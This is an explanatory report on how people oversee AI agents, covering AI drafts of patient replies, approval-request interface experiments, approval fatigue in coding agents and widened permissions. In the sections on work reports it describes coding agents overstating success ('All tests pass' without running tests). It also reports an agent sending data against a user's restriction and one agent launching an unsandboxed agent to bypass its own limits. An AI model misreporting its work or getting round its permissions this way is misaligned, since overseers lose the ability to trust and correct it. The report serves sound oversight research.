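The team used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and only 700 messages for the evaluations. For 300 of these messages, the team had the replies that clinicians actually sent. Paid nurses answered another 300, writing what they would include if they had unlimited time. The last 100 were partly synthetic, so the team could publish them without exposing patients. No clinician edited an AI draft, because the hospital network didn't allow the models to be used on live messages.

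EditJudge compares each AI draft with a clinician's own reply. It splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and for each one a second AI model searches the draft for a passage the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite. If there is none, the clinician would have to add that sentence. Any part of the draft left unmatched would have to be deleted. On 50 test examples, the second model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time about whether a match existed.

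The method then combines the counts into one score, where M is the number of matches, A the additions and D the deletions:

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match the draft. Then M (matching sentences) is 2, A (added) is 2 and D (deleted) is 8, which gives a score of 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 29% reduction in editing, assuming that adding a sentence takes as much effort as deleting one.

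That reduction is smaller than it sounds because it compares editing the draft (ten changes) with deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply (14 changes). A clinician who starts with a blank page has only four sentences to write. The draft may still help, since deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, but the score can't show that it saves time.

For privacy reasons, the team used only three small models on real messages: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Aloe, a version of Llama adapted for healthcare. They tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on the 100 partly synthetic messages. Gemini scored highest, at 0.26, when its instructions listed eight themes found in good replies, such as empathy, follow-up questions and backup plans. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of each draft matched the clinician's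 reply. For a ten-sentence reply, a clinician would keep roughly four sentences from the draft, write six more and delete 17.

One of the small models, trained to prefer replies that covered the eight themes, scored 0.25. The small models averaged at most 0.15 with any method on the replies that clinicians had actually sent, often under time pressure.

The team also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average score was only 0.24, so competent clinicians evidently write quite different replies to the same patient. A low score doesn't prove that a draft is bad, because much of the editing that the method predicts reflects personal judgement and habit more than errors.

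More worryingly, without adaptation, the small models included a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, while clinicians did so in 34% and 19% of their replies. The models' drafts rarely included questions. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some adjustment to her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant.

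Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies on average, compared with 2% of the unadapted drafts. But most of that gap comes from clinicians who were shown a prompt for each theme as they wrote. In replies sent during ordinary work, clinicians asked about symptoms only 5% of the time. Busy clinicians also omit these questions, and a draft without them doesn't remind clinicians to ask.

Using the eight themes, which are the same for every clinician, improved accuracy by 33% over unadapted models. Gemini's best score was a 26% reduction in editing. Dartmouth's news release attributes both figures to adapting AI to individual physicians, but Seegmiller and colleagues didn't test that. They recommend it because clinicians differ so much.

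Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft would substantially help clinicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. Even the best drafts in the study needed about 75% editing, which he says may take more time and energy than writing from scratch. But he also reports that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, which need only small edits.

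### How typical the results are

In the early pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used no more than 20% of the drafts on average. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* describes one of these pilots, at Stanford, where use reached 20% within five weeks. Reading and writing times didn't change, but clinicians reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion.

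*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* covers 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health. With AI drafts, they spent more time reading messages, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. They still valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. The drafts may have been a relief even though they saved no time, because correcting a text can be less tiring than writing one from scratch.

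*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports much higher use at a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages. They spent less time writing when they kept a good part of the draft, but more time reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. Low use alone is therefore less likely to explain the lack of time savings.

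The results on editing are less consistent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI drafts, found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. Yet in Biro's experiment, up to 45% of physicians sent a faulty draft unedited. Clinicians in live pilots could ignore weak drafts and knew that a patient would read the reply, so unedited drafts may go out less often in practice than Biro's figures suggest. Those figures are still more direct evidence on missed errors, because counts of used or edited drafts don't show how many mistakes reached patients.

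AI drafts can contain serious errors even when no one has planted them. In another study covered by the review, physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients risked severe harm or death if sent unedited. In many other comparisons, reviewers rated AI drafts equal to clinicians' replies in accuracy and higher in empathy. A model may write well on average and still make a few dangerous mistakes, so both findings can be true.

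All 23 studies in Hu's review took place in the United States, 16 of them in simulations, and none included the views of patients who had received AI-drafted replies. Better evidence on errors may come from Stanford Health Care. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), researchers there assembled 146,681 records, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. The total is close to Dartmouth's by coincidence, but these records include the drafts the hospital's system produced at the time, so researchers can examine what clinicians changed before sending a reply.

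### What carries over to office email

Fluent writing can hide errors in any kind of message. Readers often take spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences as signs of carelessness, but a model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. The physicians in Biro's experiment had years of training and still sent polished replies that missed an emergency. An office worker approving a courteous email about a contract has no obvious advantage over them in catching errors, except where the worker knows the facts better than the agent does.

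Omissions are even harder to notice, because the draft contains no wrong sentence. Suppose a customer writes that a machine has started to smell of burning and asks when the next service is due. An agent checks the calendar and drafts a reply with the correct date. Someone who reads only the draft will find nothing to fix, though the reply should have told the customer to switch the machine off. The user is more likely to notice the omission if they read the customer's email and decide what the answer must contain before looking at the draft. This takes extra time, so it makes most sense for messages where a missing warning or question could cause harm.

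Unused drafts will probably burden users of desktop agent apps as well as doctors. An agent that drafts a reply to every email, including newsletters, leaves the user to sort through unneeded drafts. It would help more by listing the emails that seem to need an answer and drafting replies only to those the user selects.

Other results may not transfer to office messages. A wrong date in an office email rarely endangers anyone, so some users can reasonably accept more mistakes than a doctor could. Some office emails also leave less to judgement than replies to patients do. Drafts of meeting confirmations, for example, should need less editing because most people would write them in much the same words, whereas two clinicians may answer the same symptom differently.

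Both samples are also small, with 20 physicians from one region in Biro's experiment and 75 people at one health system in the New York study. The exact percentages are a poor guide to how an accountant or a sales manager would behave.

Many of the models are also old. The live trials in Hu's review used GPT-4, and better models have come out since even the newest ones tested at Dartmouth. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages. They preferred replies from two systems run by a hospital to Epic's drafts and thought those replies would need less editing. The systems differed more in completeness and empathy than in correctness. Some of the recommendations still raised concerns, and the researchers concluded that a person must review replies before patients receive them.

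Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may check their drafts less. Suppose an agent drafts 50 emails a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 100. If the user missed two thirds of the mistakes, as Biro's physicians did, one or two emails with serious mistakes would go out each working week. If Biro and colleagues are right that reliable drafts make people less watchful, the user would miss a larger share.

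## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown

The physicians in Biro's experiment could read the full drafts they sent but still missed about two thirds of the errors. A person approving an agent's action often sees much less, perhaps only a tool, a recipient and a file name. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether people decide better when the app shows them more or arranges the same facts differently.

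### The auditor's email, shown in four ways

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment on requests such as sending report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, but the file contains raw invoice rows, and the user said "summary totals only".

The experiment compared four interfaces. The first, a conventional request, briefly described the action. The second, a detailed request, added the exact tool, file and recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of approving the action.

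Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen opens with the original instruction, word for word, so reviewers don't have to rely on memory.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the software's own record, not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the review, the software checks again.
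- **Combine the action with its history.** Directly above the buttons, the ledger states that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass it to the auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** Reviewers can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and the ledger shows missing evidence as missing.

The ledger doesn't label the email a violation. Reviewers have to compare the consequence with the instruction and decide for themselves.

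### A record of where each file came from

An agent that has followed a planted instruction is a poor source for the statement about raw rows. The ledger therefore relies on separate software that records each tool call and its effects. This software keeps a graph of which files the agent derived from others, which it copied, and whom it allowed to open them. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to make it. If L(z) stands for the set of origins of a file z, and the agent makes a file z′ from the files z₁ to zₖ, the rule is:

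L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file's origins include all the origins of its inputs, so copying or renaming report.csv doesn't hide its connection to the invoices.

The software can't settle the matter from a file's origins alone, though, because a genuine file of totals also comes from the invoices. It has to know whether the agent added up the rows or only selected them. In the invoice example, the recorded step shows that the agent selected them.

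Before a consequential action, the software compares the expected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tested it without human reviewers on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions. It identified 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. That number fell to 48 when the researchers removed the links between files, and to 51 when part of the activity record was missing.

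Records could often be incomplete in an ordinary agent-management app, where an agent may use a connector that records little of what it did. If the software misses a violation, the reviewer gets no statement pointing to it, but in the experiment with people, every statement was correct.

### What 80 reviewers approved

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of the four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

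| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the conventional request, people approved more than half of the actions they should have stopped. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The log and the ledger contained identical facts, so comparing them shows the effect of how the facts were arranged. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval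 from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore help a lot, barely help, or do slight harm. The evidence that it saves time compared with the log is a little firmer. The estimated saving is about five seconds per decision, with an interval that just excludes zero.

The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain these cases and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

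The better interfaces also take longer. At the median times, reviewing 100 conventional requests would take about 27 minutes, and reviewing 100 in the ledger would take about 55. These are rough figures, since a few very long decisions would push the real totals up.

The value of the extra 28 minutes depends on how many requests are harmful. If only one in 100 were harmful and the approval rates stayed the same, the ledger would lower the chance of approving it from 55% to 24%, but the user would also refuse about six more legitimate requests. That would be worthwhile if the harmful request would expose a client's accounts, but not if all 100 requests concerned something as minor as lunch. The approval rates would probably change, though, because people pay less attention when nearly every request is harmless, and half the requests these volunteers saw were harmful.

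### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Hossain's reviewers judged an action before it happened. Microsoft's Magentic-UI also asks for approval before an irreversible step, such as a payment. In addition, people can edit the agent's plan beforehand, which the designers call co-planning, and inspect a trace afterwards. The trace describes each action, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots of the browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

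Participants in the first study used the existing interface and ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. It also assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and two participants noticed this assumption.

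Many participants found the trace long and repetitive. It could also be wrong. One person who added side dishes to the pizza order read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

In the second study, the researchers showed people tasks an agent had finished and asked whether its answer was correct. They tested three kinds of handmade summary, with the full trace also available. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A cited summary linked phrases in a short text to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task. Each format was used with different tasks, so differences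 in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price on a website, and a flowchart of the plan would not show that mistake.

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with a version of the original interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

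Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results and corrects for small samples. A g of 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the old one. The g is −0.65, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the design may not have saved any time.

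Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a small effect (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design. The gain came entirely from accepting two correct answers that they had wrongly rejected with the original interface.

When participants missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the original (3.6). The effect is large (g = 0.85), but its interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero. For someone reviewing an email, this added confidence would be worse than no improvement, because a person who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to look again.

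The ticks may be partly responsible, as the researchers suspect. The ticks were based on the trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside the mistake. The Cumulative Consent Ledger took its statements from an independent record, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than log readers' confidence did. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the source of the statements explains this result, but designers have good reason not to turn an agent's own claims into ticks.

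People are much better at noticing a failure that the interface makes visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made an automated check fail, but when the faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. An email that contradicts the user's instruction produces no error message, so the approval request has to make the contradiction visible in some other way.

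### How agents' summaries depart from their work

Many people read the agent's closing summary and little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 of these summaries with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%).

They also examined 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work that established less than it claimed. One agent ran a code checker and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean", though that line shows only that the check ran. Another agent announced that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the old version.

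Users needed a median of three further messages, and an average of more than four, to sort out such a claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should state what the agent checked, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. If a program had started only in a simplified test, for example, the agent would say so and add that nobody had yet tried the full application. They haven't tested whether people make better decisions with reports written this way.

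Inaccurate reporting by agents may be taking up a larger share of users' complaints. Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's work. Inaccurate reporting featured in 23% of the episodes, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes fell over the same period, so agents weren't necessarily misreporting their work more often. The count also leaves out false claims that developers believed.

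Summaries also leave out a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' final messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A summary that listed every file the agent opened would be useless. But a reader can't tell whether the missing 55 actions were all routine or included the one that copied the raw invoice rows.

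Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the agents' earlier plans. When an agent kept to its plan, its report generally matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead. A closing summary that matches the plan a user approved is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed it. In one of their examples, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests.

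An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, lists nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers should spend their time on confident claims of success.

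The other three studies overlap because Yang, Tang and Kraishan all drew at least some of their sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers agreed to share. None of the three examined office work. An agent that handles email could plausibly make the same kind of mistake, such as reporting that it "sent the reconciled totals" when it attached the wrong file, but nobody has measured how often that happens.

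### Designing for the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame much of this on how companies design agents. They argue that today's interfaces are built around the agent, presenting its plans, reasoning and tool calls as they arise and leaving the person to work out which matter. They want developers to start from what a supervisor needs to understand, and to give that the same priority as the agent's abilities.

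Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep people thinking. An app could ask users to record their own decision before showing the agent's recommendation, or prompt them at an important moment to name the assumption behind their approval. It could group related actions so that users judge them together. An employer could plant known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them, although they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

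They also warn that training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, if a company treats users' approvals as a sign of good work and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly. They offer no evidence that this has happened.

The invoice experiment supports their main criticism. A conventional request describes the agent's next step but omits the user's restriction, and people approved harmful actions less than half as often when they had the ledger. In the third Magentic-UI study, however, participants caught no more wrong answers with the new design, even though it started from what the user had asked for. Mitchell and colleagues don't expect better interfaces to be enough. They also recommend breaks, training and regular practice at doing the task without AI, because a person who has forgotten how to reconcile invoices can't judge whether an agent did it properly.

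### What a request to send an email should show

These studies suggest what a better approval request for the auditor's email would contain. Experiments directly support some of the items, while others are inferences from what people missed or asked for.

| What the request shows | In the auditor's email | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | The auditor's address, the sending account and report.csv | Tested: exact details went with fewer harmful approvals. Including the account is an inference |
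| The user's instruction, word for word | "Summary totals only" | Tested together with a log, not separately |
| The consequence, including where the attachment came from | The auditor would receive raw rows copied from the invoices | Tested: the gain over a plain log is uncertain |
| Links to the recorded steps | The step in which the agent selected the rows | Tested only as part of the whole ledger |
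| Assumptions and missing information | The agent assumed that two supplier names belong to different companies | Mixed: participants valued this, but caught no more errors with the design that included it |
| What the agent checked and what it didn't | The totals match the accounts; nobody has confirmed the promise to settle differences by Friday | Inference from false claims in coding reports |
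| The full message, below the one it answers | The auditor's question and the agent's reply | Inference |
| Whether the user can undo the action | The user can't take the file back once the auditor has read it | Recommended after interviews and a survey; effect untested |
| More choices than "Allow" and "Deny" | Edit the text, remove the file, refuse this email or stop the task | Requested by users; effect untested |

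The exact action and the user's instruction should come first, since they have the best support and take only a few seconds to read. The consequence should come from the app's record of what the agent did and appear next to the buttons, where Hossain and colleagues put it. If the app can't trace the attachment, the request should list its origin as unknown, because leaving this out would make the email look safer than it is.

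The request shouldn't carry a general green tick or a label such as "verified". This is an inference from the Magentic-UI results, since nobody has compared requests with and without ticks. A tick beside the whole email would seem to cover the promise about Friday as well as the totals. A specific statement, such as "the totals match the accounts", shows the user what the software compared, so the user can still question the promise.

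The advice on undoing actions comes from *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems show whether an action is reversible and distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. In the invoice task, the agent was allowed to email the auditor, but the user did not intend it to send raw rows. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. Someone who refuses the attachment may still want the agent to send the totals. If the user can refuse only by choosing "Deny", the agent may abandon the email or try to deliver the same file another way.

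*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes existing products that let users approve a plan and attach comments or changes. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. For email, editing is the most useful addition, but the app must send exactly the version the user approved and show the message to the user again if the agent rewrites it afterwards.

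Showing all nine items for every message would be a mistake. A text that says "see you at six" has no attachment and makes no complicated promise, so the recipient and the text are usually enough. A longer approval request makes sense when the agent attaches a file, writes to someone new or draws on private material. Even then, most of the detail can stay hidden until the user opens it, as long as the instruction and the consequence remain visible.

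None of these experiments had people review messages an agent was about to send in their name. Hossain's volunteers judged other people's tasks, so they had no relationship with the auditor and nothing to lose if the file went out. A real user would know more about the recipient and might take more care, but would also be busy with something else. Hossain and colleagues propose testing the ledger with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. A useful version for email would put a false statement about an attachment above the "Allow" button and measure how many people open the file before sending it.

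## How attention falls as approval requests add up

Hossain's volunteers judged a set of requests, half of which were harmful. A developer who works with a coding agent all day may answer hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic has tested whether people in that position notice a single dangerous request.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study and had them work in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

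Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused. The other numbers in this table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
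|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the automated reviewer and a person would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, at least with people who behaved as these testers did.

The testers did worse on the commands that the automated reviewer also missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some of the commands were probably harder for any reviewer to recognise, in which case a second check adds less protection than its own success rate suggests.

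In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, but points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among users of coding agents, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages compare different people and don't track how any one person changed. Testers who approve everything quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which would lower the refusal rate late in sessions even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when each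 tester saw the dangerous command.

Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the result. If all the testers had refused the command as often as those who saw it early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and more than 800 would still have approved it. These testers may have brought the habit of clicking "Allow" from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to files that weren't theirs.

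### Nothing of their own to lose

A tester who approves the deletion of a folder in an artificial environment doesn't lose any work, and people adjust their attention to what is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they weren't checking low-priority work and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

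Developers protecting their own code might therefore catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though we can't tell from the experiment how many more. The automated reviewer has no files of its own to protect in either setting, so its lead over people would probably be smaller in real work. To match it, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands.

Anthropic's experiment is more realistic than others in one respect, because danger was rare and nobody had told the testers to look for it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The players knew it was a test, and about a third of the commands were threats. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. The miss rate was only 11.7% for obviously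 destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, whereas Anthropic's testers approved a "clearly dangerous" command 86% of the time.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

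| Study | How common harmful items were | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Biro's physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | About one third |
| Wauters's players | About 34% of commands | About two thirds |
| Yan's participants who approved each action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain's volunteers with a conventional request | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |

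People did worst in the studies where dangers were rarest. The tasks differ too much to conclude from the table that rarity was the reason, and Hossain's volunteers did poorly even though harmful requests were common. Still, a catch rate from a study with many planted dangers is a poor guide to how well people would do on a working day with one or none.

Nobody has repeated the vendor's study, so the 13.6% figure comes from a single experiment, although the other experiments in the table support the finding that people approve many harmful actions. With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the figure by only about two points in either direction, but different commands or instructions could change it much more. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful developer would have recognised them as harmful.

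Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that automated review would become the default. That is no reason to think the counts are wrong, but Anthropic chose what to measure. It reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the automated reviewer stopped, but not how many harmless commands each refused during the same sessions, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

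The people in the comparison were also clicking through a paid task, not reviewing as carefully as they could. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The experiment is good evidence that routine clicking gives little protection, but much weaker evidence that an automated reviewer beats a developer who reads a command before it changes a customer database.

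### Why people reject plans but approve commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic concludes from the 97% figure that many users are approving by reflex. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

People who approve more than 97% of requests may not be reading them, but the approval rate alone can't show this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are dangerous. A person who reads all of them and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while a person who approves everything without reading approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, which suggests that harmless requests really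 are that common. A perfectly attentive user might approve nearly as many. The evidence of inattention comes from the experiment, in which people approved the dangerous commands too.

People are more likely to object to a plan than to a command. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns the task the user has just described, so the user usually has an opinion about it. A request to run a shell command often concerns a technical step that the user never thought about and may not understand.

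Timing also matters. A plan arrives once, at the start, when the user is still thinking about the task and changes are easy to make. Commands arrive throughout the work, often while the user is doing something else, and refusing one may leave the agent stuck. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Someone waiting for a bug fix has a more immediate reason to click "Allow" than to read the command.

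Rejecting a plan also means something different, because the user may only want a simpler design or another library. The 39% therefore doesn't show that people would notice a harmful step in a plan. Felder's interviews, in which developers described accepting plans they didn't fully understand, give reason to doubt that they would. The figure does show that people who approve nearly every command in the same product will still object when asked about something they care about and can judge.

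A rise in approvals over time is equally hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code changes in public software projects, where a bad decision could affect real users. Over seven months, the reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approvals of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers didn't become more lenient with everyone.

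Yu and colleagues think habit is a likelier cause than justified trust, since reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so reviewers may have had more work and approved changes partly to clear the backlog.

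### Permissions that people widen to avoid being asked

Many people respond to frequent approval requests by creating rules that let some commands run without one. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had created such a rule for certain shell commands. By its count, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly safer than the first, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

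A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off. Those sessions produce no requests to count, so the 97% figure covers only people who still let Claude ask about at least some things.

OpenAI has seen the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe people who give Codex full access to avoid interruptions, and a "sizable minority" who allow every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed a Codex command that starts another agent with no sandbox and no approval requests. The first agent could then give the second any task it wasn't allowed to do itself.

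In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, agents took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have interrupted a user who approved requests by hand. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people may be less careful than they say.

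This annoyance may partly explain Anthropic's earlier finding that experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often. An app that requests approval for every harmless command can therefore leave users less protected than one that requests it rarely, because its users have more reason to turn the requests off.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Even if everyone left the requests on, asking about everything could let more danger through than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how with a simulation. The simulated reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests it has already handled:

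r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r(n) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. Up to C requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, each request lowers the chance by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

With a capacity of 25, n − C is zero after 25 requests, so r(25) = 1 and the reviewer still catches every dangerous action. After 60 requests, the reviewer is 35 over capacity, so r(60) = 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.30 and 70% of dangerous actions get through. Reliability falls to 20% at 65 requests and stays there for any further requests.

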